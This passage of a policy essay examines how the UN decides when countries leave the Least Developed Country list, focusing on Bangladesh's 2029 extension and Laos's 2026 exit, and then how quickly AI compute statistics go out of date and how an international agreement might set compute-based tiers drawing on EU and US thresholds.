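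ECOSOC's delays are harder to justify from the figures. In 2024 Tuvalu had the highest income ($6,830) and the highest HAI (92.9) of any LDC, and Kiribati also passed easily on both measures. The two countries are extremely vulnerable, and the CDP agrees that they need permanent help with climate change. But it thinks they should get that help outside the LDC category, and that keeping them on the list damages the category's credibility.

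Until the General Assembly sets a date, a country stays on the list if ECOSOC does nothing, which is how Tuvalu has remained there. After that, the country leaves on that date unless the Assembly acts. This second default is probably better for a system that expects governments to resist leaving, because anyone who wants a delay has to ask for it publicly and win a decision.

### Reasons to misreport

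A government that wants to keep its LDC benefits has a reason to understate its income, but this won't prevent graduation if the country passes on its two other scores. Much of the data behind those two scores comes from UN agencies and statistical models, so the scores are harder for a government to influence.

The World Bank's income groups depend on one number, so a small change to the national accounts can move a country close to a threshold into a different group. Viet Nam missed the upper-middle group by the smallest possible margin in 2025, but one near miss proves nothing about anyone's motives. Bodies that use the groups also have waiting periods, which reduce the immediate gain from a change of group.

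Some governments prefer to be seen as richer. In March 2025, Bangladesh's interim government considered delaying graduation but dropped the idea two days later. Its press secretary said that graduating would increase the country's dignity, according to Prothom Alo's *Graduation from LDC group in 2026 as scheduled*. The countries that refused to join the list may have had similar reasons.

If many governments were slightly distorting their figures to stay on the list, countries would bunch just short of the graduation lines. As a rough test, the table counts how many of the 45 LDCs had 2024 CDP scores within a narrow band on either side of each line.

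| Criterion and line | Width of band on each side | Just short of the line | Just past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, $1,306 | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| HAI, 66 | 3 points | 3 | 6 |
| EVI, 32 | 3 points | 5 | 6 |

Countries do not bunch on the poorer side. The last column omits countries that have already left the list, so a complete count would probably lean further towards that column. But the numbers are small, so the test could easily miss one or two governments that cheat. It also does little to detect overstated income, which would have helped a country graduate.

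### The dispute over Bangladesh's growth

The complaint in Bangladesh is that official figures overstated growth before 2024. If so, the country's income was lower than the CDP thought when it recommended graduation. Because Bangladesh is far past the graduation thresholds, it is easy to put a limit on how much this could have affected the result.

The CDP recalculated the scores for the "crisis assessment" that it wrote in May 2026, in response to the government's request for more time. LightCastle Partners' *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026), by a consultancy in Dhaka, gives the results:

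| Criterion | Line for leaving | Bangladesh, 2024 review | Bangladesh, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,306 in 2024; $1,346 in 2026 | $2,684 | $2,921 |
| HAI | 66 or more | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| EVI | 32 or less | 21.9 | 23.7 |

The CDP's formula gives a line of $1,346 for 2021 to 2023. The income figure probably covers the same years, in which case its newest data were more than two years old.

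Suppose the statistics office had reported growth of 6.5% a year for ten years when the true rate was 4.5%. Reported income would then be about 21% too high, and the correct figure would be about $2,420 instead of $2,921, still 80% above the $1,346 line. Overstatement at that rate would take about 40 years to hide an income below the line.

Even then Bangladesh would qualify for graduation, because its HAI and EVI are enough without income. Inflated GDP would lower the EVI by making farming's share of the economy look too small. But that share is only one of eight indicators, and correcting it would have to raise the indicator's score by more than 66 points to push the EVI above 32. The critics may well be right about growth, but that would change Bangladesh's eligibility only if the health, education and vulnerability data were badly wrong too.

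The CDP tested eligibility again using the existing accounts. The Financial Express quotes the committee as finding a "very low risk" that Bangladesh would fall below the thresholds in the near to medium term. None of the reported grounds for the extension concerns the reliability of the accounts.

Overstated GDP would have a more awkward effect on the debate about readiness, because it would make Bangladesh's tax revenue look weaker than it is. Revenue fell to about 6.8% of GDP in the financial year 2024–25, and the CDP treats low revenue as one of the country's main weaknesses. If GDP were 17% smaller, the same revenue would be about 8.2% of GDP, which is still low.

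### Why Bangladesh asked for more time

In 2024 the CDP checked whether five years of preparation were enough for Bangladesh and concluded that the country needed no further extension. The interim government kept to the graduation date of 24 November 2026.

The government that took office in February 2026 applied on 18 February to postpone graduation to November 2029. It argued that a series of crises had "severely disrupted" the preparations, Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029* reports. The government cited nine shocks, and the CDP separated those it had already considered in 2024 from those that had appeared or worsened since. The last column of the table roughly sorts the shocks by origin.

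| Shock | CDP's view | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| After-effects of COVID-19 and slow recovery | considered in 2024 | abroad |
| War in Ukraine, with its effect on energy and food prices | considered in 2024 | abroad |
| Tighter global finance | considered in 2024 | abroad |
| Slow recovery of trade | considered in 2024 | abroad |
| Conflicts in the Middle East and the Red Sea | new or worse | abroad |
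| Uncertainty about trade rules | new or worse | abroad |
| Irregularities in the banks | new or worse | at home |
| Change of government after the 2024 uprising | new or worse | at home |
| Shortage of money for 1.09 million Rohingya refugees | new or worse | both |

The origin of the shocks matters because the CDP's test, adopted in 2025, requires external shocks that either seriously disrupt preparations for graduation or create a significant risk that the country will stop meeting the criteria. The CDP had ruled out that risk, so Bangladesh's case depended on disruption. Only two of the nine shocks are both new and clearly external.

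The most serious shock came ten days after the letter, when war broke out in Iran on 28 February and threatened Bangladesh's supply of liquefied natural gas, 78% of which comes from Qatar. The request had looked weak against the CDP's test in February because the government was relying largely on old shocks and domestic problems, but it was considerably stronger by May.

Bangladesh's domestic problems were nevertheless real. Growth had slowed from over 7% a year to an estimated 4.1% in 2025. Non-performing loans rose from 30.6% of all loans in December 2025 to 32.3% three months later. Graduation would also raise tariffs on the country's exports, though not immediately in the European Union, which keeps LDC access open for three years afterwards. LightCastle Partners cite UNCTAD modelling in which exports would fall by 28% if Bangladesh moved from the EU's LDC scheme to its standard scheme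 for developing countries.

### What the CDP advised and what the Assembly did

According to the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*, the CDP agreed that an extension would be appropriate if Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms during that time. It wanted the government to stabilise the banks, collect more tax and spend on things that would change the economy, and it could not see how more time would help without such reforms.

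The CDP also had doubts about a three-year extension. It acknowledged that all five earlier extensions had been that long, but thought a shorter one would be "more conducive for a sustainable graduation" for a country with such comfortable margins. It worried that three years would prolong Bangladesh's dependence on trade preferences and delay its move to higher-value industry. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) reported this as a refusal to support the government's request, while officials in Dhaka, drawing on the other half of the assessment, had described the CDP's position as positive.

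On 21 July, ECOSOC took note of the CDP's conclusions and recommended that the Assembly act before 24 November. Its decision also covered Nepal, which had applied only on 15 May, according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*. If the Assembly had done nothing, both countries would have graduated on the date the Assembly had fixed in 2021.

On 29 October the Assembly moved both dates to 24 November 2029. Uruguay introduced the resolution for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. France, Canada and the European Union supported it but called for reforms in Bangladesh. Bangladesh's own foreign minister chaired the meeting as president of the Assembly that year, but this can hardly have affected the result because nobody opposed the resolution.

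The resolution cites the risks from recent conflicts and disrupted energy supplies, uncertainty in world trade, the after-effects of earlier shocks and long-standing domestic weaknesses. According to Ajker Patrika, the Assembly also noted the CDP's view that the complexity of Bangladesh's political transition merited consideration, although the current framework does not count a domestic political transition as a reason for an extension.

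All of these grounds concern readiness. Nobody at the UN argued that Bangladesh's scores were wrong or about to fall below the lines. The CDP deferred Myanmar, by contrast, because the data were out of date and the sources disagreed. Nepal's case falls between the two. It cited climate disasters, political change and disruption to trade and tourism, according to Outlook India, and its margin in 2024 was so small that another shock could make it lose its eligibility as well as its preparation time.

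The Assembly gave Bangladesh more than the CDP had advised. The CDP had also made its support conditional on reform, but the resolution only suggests that Bangladesh reform and asks it to include regular updates in its annual report to the CDP. A condition on what a government does during an extension is hard to enforce anyway, because the extension has already begun.

LightCastle Partners point out that Bangladesh faces no formal penalty if it fails to reform. They see the CDP's statement that it will not support another extension as the only real pressure. That pressure is limited because the Assembly can act without the CDP. Angola once went straight to the Assembly after its oil income fell and won an extension with Portugal's help, according to Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms*.

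The vote came 26 days before the graduation date. For more than eight months after the request, a garment exporter signing contracts for 2027 could not be sure which status Bangladesh would have. The EU's three extra years reduced this uncertainty for exports to the largest market, but other importers have their own rules.

### Laos leaves on the original date

Laos graduated on 24 November 2026, the day Bangladesh and Nepal had also been due to graduate. The same resolution had given all three countries five years to prepare, and Laos did not have the best scores. The table gives each country's margins at the 2024 review.

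| Country | Income compared with the line | HAI above the line | EVI inside the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 2.1 times | 11.5 points | 10.1 points | on the list until 2029 |
| Laos | 1.9 times | 8.8 points | 2.2 points | left in 2026 |
| Nepal | $6 short | 10.3 points | 2.3 points | on the list until 2029 |

Laos's economy was hardly healthier. Its public debt was about 87% of GDP in 2025, and the government spent 16% of its budget on interest, compared with 10% on health and education together. Fuel and transport had also become more expensive.

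Laos had less to lose from graduation than Bangladesh, which may explain part of the difference. Nearly two-thirds of Lao goods exports go to South-East Asian neighbours and their free-trade partners, and most of these should stay duty-free, according to CafeF's *Lào đạt thành tựu lịch sử sau 55 năm*. In Bangladesh, 73% of exports depend on LDC preferences.

Laos will lose its remaining benefits gradually, mostly by the end of 2029. Its government wants to qualify by then for an EU scheme that would let its exporters sell at low or zero tariffs. When Laos left the list, the Assembly was considering a resolution calling on trading partners to continue their trade support until 2031. Laos may therefore keep much of what Bangladesh has gained from its extension, even though Laos is no longer on the list.

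### New rules for graduation

The CDP began a review of the whole framework in 2025, because crises had become more frequent and had disrupted several graduations. It changed some procedures on its own authority:

- After a second pass it will recommend graduation unless it finds a significant risk that the country will stop qualifying in the near to medium term.
- It will normally consider deferring a country only if the government asks for this in writing.
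- It will normally say that a country needs five years to prepare, though the standard remains three.

The second rule suits a country like the Comoros, whose government shared the CDP's doubts, better than it suits Myanmar. The CDP traced Myanmar's decline to a military takeover, and a government in that position may not want to admit that things have got worse. The word "normally" presumably allows for such cases.

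Other changes need a new Assembly resolution. The CDP has proposed that the Assembly should:

- make five years the standard preparation period;
- require every extension to go through a written request, a CDP recommendation, ECOSOC's endorsement and an Assembly decision;
- give guidance on how ECOSOC may defer a recommendation, and a way forward for countries whose cases are stuck there;
- set a fixed transition of nine years after graduation, with the CDP monitoring the country throughout;
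- let a country rejoin during those nine years if it no longer meets the graduation criteria and the setback is more than temporary.

On this schedule, a country that first qualified in 2024 would be recommended for graduation in 2027, graduate in about 2032 and be monitored until about 2041. Member states have since set up a General Assembly working group on smooth transition, which the United Nations describes as a way to strengthen support for graduating countries.

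The proposed rule on readmission would fill a gap. By 2024 Angola met only the ordinary income line, so the CDP stopped treating it as a graduating country. If Angola had already left the list in 2021 on its income alone, it could not have come back, because its income was still well above the entry line, but under the proposed rule it could have applied for readmission.

The four-step rule for extensions would have ruled out Angola's direct appeal to the Assembly, but it would not have changed the outcome for Bangladesh, which went through every step and still received the three years that the CDP had advised against. Since the Assembly would make the rule, it could presumably also make an exception in a later resolution.

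### Whether anyone should be able to override the scores

Myanmar is the best argument for letting people override a formula. It had met all three graduation criteria at three reviews in a row, and a strict rule would have removed its trade preferences while its economy was collapsing. No plausible change to the thresholds would have prevented this, because the data did not yet reflect recent events.

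Angola's extension supports the same conclusion, although the process was poor. The Assembly granted it on political grounds and without the CDP's recommendation. The extension was still the right result, because Angola's income kept falling and three years later the country no longer qualified to graduate.

But overrides tend to keep countries on the list longer. Every decision in the table of objections did so, apart from the refusals to enter. Governments ask for delays and nobody has much reason to oppose them. The exporters who compete with Bangladesh's garment makers did not speak in the Assembly, and the EU, which gives up the tariff revenue, supported the extension. Only the CDP, the one body in the process whose members do not represent governments, wanted a shorter extension.

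The extensions are also suspiciously uniform in length. Solomon Islands received three years after disasters and unrest, and Angola received the same after an oil shock. Bangladesh and Nepal each received three years in the same resolution, although their margins were very different. The lengths would vary more if each body were estimating how long a country needs.

Keeping a country on the list after it has stopped resembling the others also makes the list less useful to researchers and small donors who use it to find the poorest countries. Bangladesh's income was already twice the LDC average in 2024, and the label will fit it less and less well until 2029.

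Separating doubts about data from doubts about readiness would help with most of this. When the figures are wrong or out of date, as in Myanmar, it makes sense to delay the decision, because nobody knows the right answer yet. When the figures are sound but the country needs time, as in Bangladesh, it is better in principle to change the label on time and phase out the benefits more slowly, as the Assembly was considering for Laos.

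The Assembly decides which countries are on the LDC list, but it doesn't control the trade benefits that come with being listed. It can only ask trading partners to continue their support for Laos, whereas Bangladesh, by staying on the list, still qualifies for every scheme that importers have written for LDCs. As long as that is so, a government facing higher tariffs will rightly prefer an extension to a promise of gradual change.

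## How quickly figures on AI compute go out of date

The UN can postpone Bangladesh's graduation until 2029 because national income seldom changes by more than a few per cent a year. But the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so a compute figure can be misleading within months. Estimates also differ because researchers count different things.

### What a national figure would count

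Most public estimates of AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare chips with Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

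Chips do far fewer operations per second on longer numbers, so compute figures depend on numerical precision. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's national target for 2025 was 300 billion billion operations per second at 32 bits. Reading that as an 8-bit figure would give about 150,000 H100-equivalents, several times too few.

An agreement could use any of these measures:

| Measure | How outsiders learn it | When |
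|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered | chip makers' earnings reports, analysts' price estimates | one to three months after the quarter ends |
| Chips running | satellite images, building permits, company statements | as sites open, if anyone has found them |
| Chips owned | company accounts, analysts' estimates | about three months after the quarter ends |
| Chips rented | occasional disclosures, press reports of contracts | months later or never |
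| Chips inside the country | customs records, estimates of home production | after customs offices publish |
| Operations used in a training run | the developer, or an estimate from the hardware and training time | around the model's release, or never |

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The gap between sale and use may be longer than the installation time, however, because chip makers may book a sale before the cloud company has the chips. A delivery figure from three months ago may therefore be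 a fair estimate of what is running today.

Running chips also leave physical traces. For its database of data centres, Epoch AI starts with satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers count the cooling units outside a building and the fans on each unit to work out how much heat the site can remove, and from that they estimate how much power the computers use. They infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases, then divide the power by what one chip and its surrounding equipment need. If a chip draws 1,000 watts and the surrounding equipment raises the total to 1.74 times that, a factor Epoch AI uses for many servers, 100 megawatts would supply about 57,000 chips.

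About 80% of these power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another once led to an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin. On 6 November 2026 the database covered an estimated 45% of the world's running AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The researchers often do not know who uses a site, even when they have analysed it well.

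Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers only ownership, but most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Rented compute can also pass from one company to another without any chip moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

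A chip in Malaysia that belongs to a Singaporean cloud company and runs a Chinese customer's models could be counted as Malaysian, Singaporean or Chinese compute. Current US export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's estimates for China exclude this rented compute.

The size of a training run is the total number of operations it performs over weeks or months. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand H100s working at a third of their peak 8-bit speed would take about three months to perform that many. A state's chips therefore show roughly which runs are possible there, but not which have taken place.

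### Estimates by country

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, added up the performance of known AI supercomputers by location. The newest estimate, which Epoch AI published on 27 October 2026 and lists in its *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to work out where chips ended up and includes the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner.

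| Basis | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of supercomputers | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Where chips ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Owner | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |

All three put the United States far ahead, but China's share varies by a factor of three. Part of this variation comes from coverage. In Pilz and colleagues' data, China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell to 15%, but they are unsure whether the rise was real or appeared because they knew of few systems. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also use Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They omit China from their chart of planned clusters because there is too little information on its projects.

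Smuggling explains much of the rest. The ownership estimate excludes chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these in two ways. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, then scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. The first gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling is detected, and the researchers allow for a rate anywhere between 10% and 80%.

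Chinese companies held roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents of chips bought legally or made by Huawei. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips gives China about 9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, close to the 10% from customs records. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate give 7% and 14%, so not knowing how many chips were smuggled is enough to leave China's share uncertain by a factor of two.

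Customs records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. As with the separate income series of the World Bank and the UN, a large gap between two records of the same thing is a useful warning that the data may be unreliable. Estimates of China's own chip production vary too. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, suspect that the lower figure covers only chips made entirely in China.

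Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of AI compute, though they have long been among the leaders in scientific supercomputing.

### The effect of a time lag

Suppose a quantity grows by a factor of g every year and the newest figure is L years old. The true value today is the old figure multiplied by

g^L

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, or about 1.6 every six months (2.5^0.5). If a state's compute grew at that rate, a six-month-old record showing 100,000 H100-equivalents would mean the state now had about 158,000.

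The computing power of all AI chips is growing at a similar rate to that of the leading machines. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Sales add to the stock, so if they grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at that rate too, but after a surge like that of 2023 the stock grows faster than sales for a while. In 2025 the stock tripled, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. The newest figure for total capacity, published in Epoch AI's *AI chips* on 18 November 2026, is growth of 2.6 times in a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a higher rate, 3.3 times a year, because its average starts in 2022 and so includes the surge.

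The table applies the formula to four lags from the income data. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Lag | Where it occurs in income data | Economy growing 5% a year | Leading supercomputers (2.5) | Total AI compute (2.6) | Leading training runs (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
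| 6 months | Bank's groups take effect | 1.02 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 14 months | CDP meets, newest income year | 1.06 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 18 months | Bank's groups lapse | 1.08 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 32 months | CDP meets, middle of its three-year average | 1.14 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 73 |

After 32 months, a figure for the economy would be about 12% too low, and a figure for the leading supercomputers would be too low by a factor of more than 11. The last row slightly overstates the error from averaging, because the latest year is the largest and raises the average most. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, a three-year average is about 1.3 times the middle year's figure, and the true value would be about nine times the average. At the same rate, compute would increase more than 500-fold over the 83 months between Bangladesh's income data and its planned exit from the Least Developed Country category.

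Fast growth in compute also quickly uses up the margin between two thresholds. The UN's income threshold for leaving the Least Developed Country category is 20% above the one for entering it. An economy growing 5% a year takes almost four years to grow by 20%, while a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year takes about ten weeks.

Shares of global AI compute go out of date much more slowly than totals, because a state's share changes only when its stock grows at a different rate from the world's. According to Epoch AI, the five largest US cloud and internet companies held 63% of global AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Their share rose by about an eighth while the world's stock more than tripled.

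The formula gives an average, but a small state's stock can grow in jumps. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a state with 50,000 H100-equivalents opened one site with 200,000, its total would be five times as large, and no growth rate calculated from its past would have predicted this.

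The growth rate can go out of date as well. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so someone who had updated an old sales figure by assuming growth of 2.5 times a year would have ended up with a number 2.4 times too low. Epoch AI has found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not recognised any sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter ending in July 2026. Meanwhile, shipments of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) from their supplier, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the 1.8 million or so that China had in total at the end of 2025.

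### Revised figures and missing ones

Estimates of compute change after publication, as national accounts do. On 29 January 2026, You and colleagues raised their estimate of the capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, although their estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%. Experts had told them that Google switched to newer and faster chips sooner than they had assumed. TPUs provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the revision applied evenly, it added about a million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Chinese companies owned.

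Company disclosures occasionally let researchers check their estimates. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 3 million of its Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model of You and colleagues gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer, and they explained only part of the difference. Legal cases also change some old figures. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The case accounted for about 141,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling, and other records had placed those chips outside China.

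Revisions this large would be serious for national income but matter less for compute, which grows much faster. Algeria's 13.3% revision of its GDP equals about two and a half years of growth at 5% a year. The 36% revision of TPU capacity equals four months of growth at 2.5 times a year. So a revision can easily cause a larger error than a normal lag in income figures, but it usually causes a smaller one in compute figures. China is an exception, because the upper end of the interval for smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end.

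Tests of what AI systems can do are also revised. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length here is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2026 METR published a correction that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. That June, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them. Like Cabo Verde's income figures, these scores have vintages, and a score on the old problems is not comparable with one on the corrected set.

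Data on training compute have the largest gaps. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a year later its training run was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of. If the trend of fivefold growth a year had continued, the largest run by then would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Other developers had released stronger models without publishing their training compute. For the period after early 2025, Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models, whose developers do not share the trained model itself. The largest training run can therefore grow without any change in the known record.

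Extrapolating from the trend would not fill this gap reliably, because a developer's newer and better model can take less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 with a very large pre-training run, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. For GPT-5, it relied more on post-training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the answers it gets right. At the time, extra compute improved models more in post-training than in pre-training, so OpenAI could get a better model without another pre-training run on that scale. Extending the trend would have overestimated GPT-5's compute, and ranking the two models by compute would have put the weaker one first.

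### More from the same chips

Even a complete, up-to-date count of chips means something different a year later, because each unit of compute can do more by then.

Some of the improvement is in the hardware but does not appear in a count of operations, because chips that run AI models also need fast memory and fast connections to one another. Epoch AI's index of inference performance takes these into account. On that index, the world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long series of steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. An average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before.

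Better models and software have done more than better chips to make AI cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. AI chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective per year, so even at the low end, a factor of about seven must come from smaller models, better software and perhaps lower profit margins. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has almost 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. A few benchmarks don't give a full comparison, and a small model can still be expensive to develop, but it needs much less hardware to run.

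The formula can include these gains. If efficiency improves by a factor of a every year, what a state can do with its chips grows by a factor of (g × a)^L over L years. Suppose g is 2.5 and a is 2, which is well below the fall in running costs. An 18-month-old figure then understates what the state can do by a factor of 11, compared with 4 for the chips alone. Even a state that bought no chips in those 18 months, and whose record was accurate, could do 2.8 times as much with the chips it already had.

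## Writing data rules for AI tiers

An agreement that puts heavier duties on states with more compute would, like the World Bank and the CDP, have to settle what to count, on which date, and what to do about figures that are old, wrong or missing. The compute thresholds already written into European Union and United States rules are a useful second model, because the drafters knew that compute grows several-fold a year.

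### The EU and US thresholds

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide AI models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an annotated copy of that part of the law, the Commission presumes that a model has the capabilities relevant to systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can usually tell in advance that they will cross it, because they plan training runs long beforehand and allocate the compute up front, according to the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

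The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The text in force on 27 July 2026 still has 10²⁵ operations, although training Grok 4 had taken about 50 times as much a year earlier. The European Commission's *Recital 111* mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the figure. Leading developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold catches models that are increasingly far behind theirs. Developers also get more out of each operation, so models just under the threshold become more capable. The first trend is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it, and the duty to update is probably hard to carry out when the law does not settle which matters more.

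In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued a rule that put countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could expect a refusal, and all the others faced a cap, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of chip capacity, per country for 2025 to 2027 combined. That is about 50,000 H100 chips. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

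BIS planned to count exports against the caps from 1 January 2025 and to publish a running total of the chips it had licensed, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies need a licence before they ship chips, so the total would have included chips that had not yet shipped. But it would have been incomplete, because companies with a special authorisation had their own allowances and orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents did not count towards the cap.

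The rule never took full effect. BIS announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is a precedent for counting chips but not for moving countries between tiers, because the US government had assigned countries to tiers largely by how far it trusted them.

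### What a delay costs

The UN tolerates delays of several years because late graduation does limited harm. Importing countries forgo some tariff revenue, and a country keeps support it no longer needs. Graduating a country too early can put garment workers out of a job, so the UN makes leaving the category slower than joining it.

In an AI agreement, late data does the greater harm. If the duties include reporting large training runs or letting inspectors test new models, a state in the wrong tier can finish a run before those duties apply to it. The largest known run would take 100,000 H100s about three months. Once a developer has released the trained model for anyone to download, imposing duties later cannot undo the release.

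This difference is real, but there are some limits to it:

- A state slightly above the line is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below it, so a delay of a few weeks costs little. A delay of a year is another matter, because the state may have tripled its stock by then.
- The United States and China would be above any sensible line from the first day. Late figures would matter mostly for the states behind them, which hold a small share of the world's chips.
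- Putting a state in the upper tier too early has costs that are also hard to reverse. Inspectors may see commercial secrets, and a government that feels wronged may leave the agreement. CSIS warned that countries in the capped US tier might build an AI industry of their own outside American control.
- If the upper tier also brought benefits, such as easier access to chips, some governments would want to enter it early and would have reason to overstate their compute.

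A drafter should therefore try to cut delays from years to weeks. Removing the last few weeks would help much less, and the added false alarms might outweigh the benefit.

### What to measure, and whose compute it is

The World Bank uses one published number, so anyone can check its result. This is worth copying for AI tiers because rival states will want to check each other. But several countries can have a claim to the same chip, whereas a person's income normally belongs to one country.

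The US has begun to count compute by customer. Under a November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. This closes much of the route by which Chinese companies rented chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, far below the old country caps. Three details would be useful in a treaty. The count includes companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries. Operators must add up sites that work as a single pool, so they cannot stay under the threshold by splitting capacity. Finally, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can come under the rule when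 their use changes.

A treaty could count the chips on a state's territory, then the chips its companies own or rent anywhere, and use the larger total. Some chips would count for two states, which does no harm because the totals need not add up to the world's stock. The rule would burden host states. CSIS cites projections made before the restrictions that Malaysia's data centres would reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, much of it for foreign companies. Malaysia would have duties for compute it does not use, though it is also the only state that can send inspectors into the buildings.

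An AI agreement could use several criteria, as the CDP does, but with the opposite rule. A country has to pass two of three tests to graduate because the UN is most concerned about graduating it too soon. An agreement designed mainly to avoid missing a capable state would put a state in the upper tier if it passed either of two tests, such as a stock of chips or a single very large training run. This rule would also put more states in the upper tier by mistake. If each test had the 27% chance of a wrong reading from the earlier model of a country just below a line, and the errors were independent, a state just below both lines would be wrongly placed in the upper tier 47% of the time.

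### Moving the line

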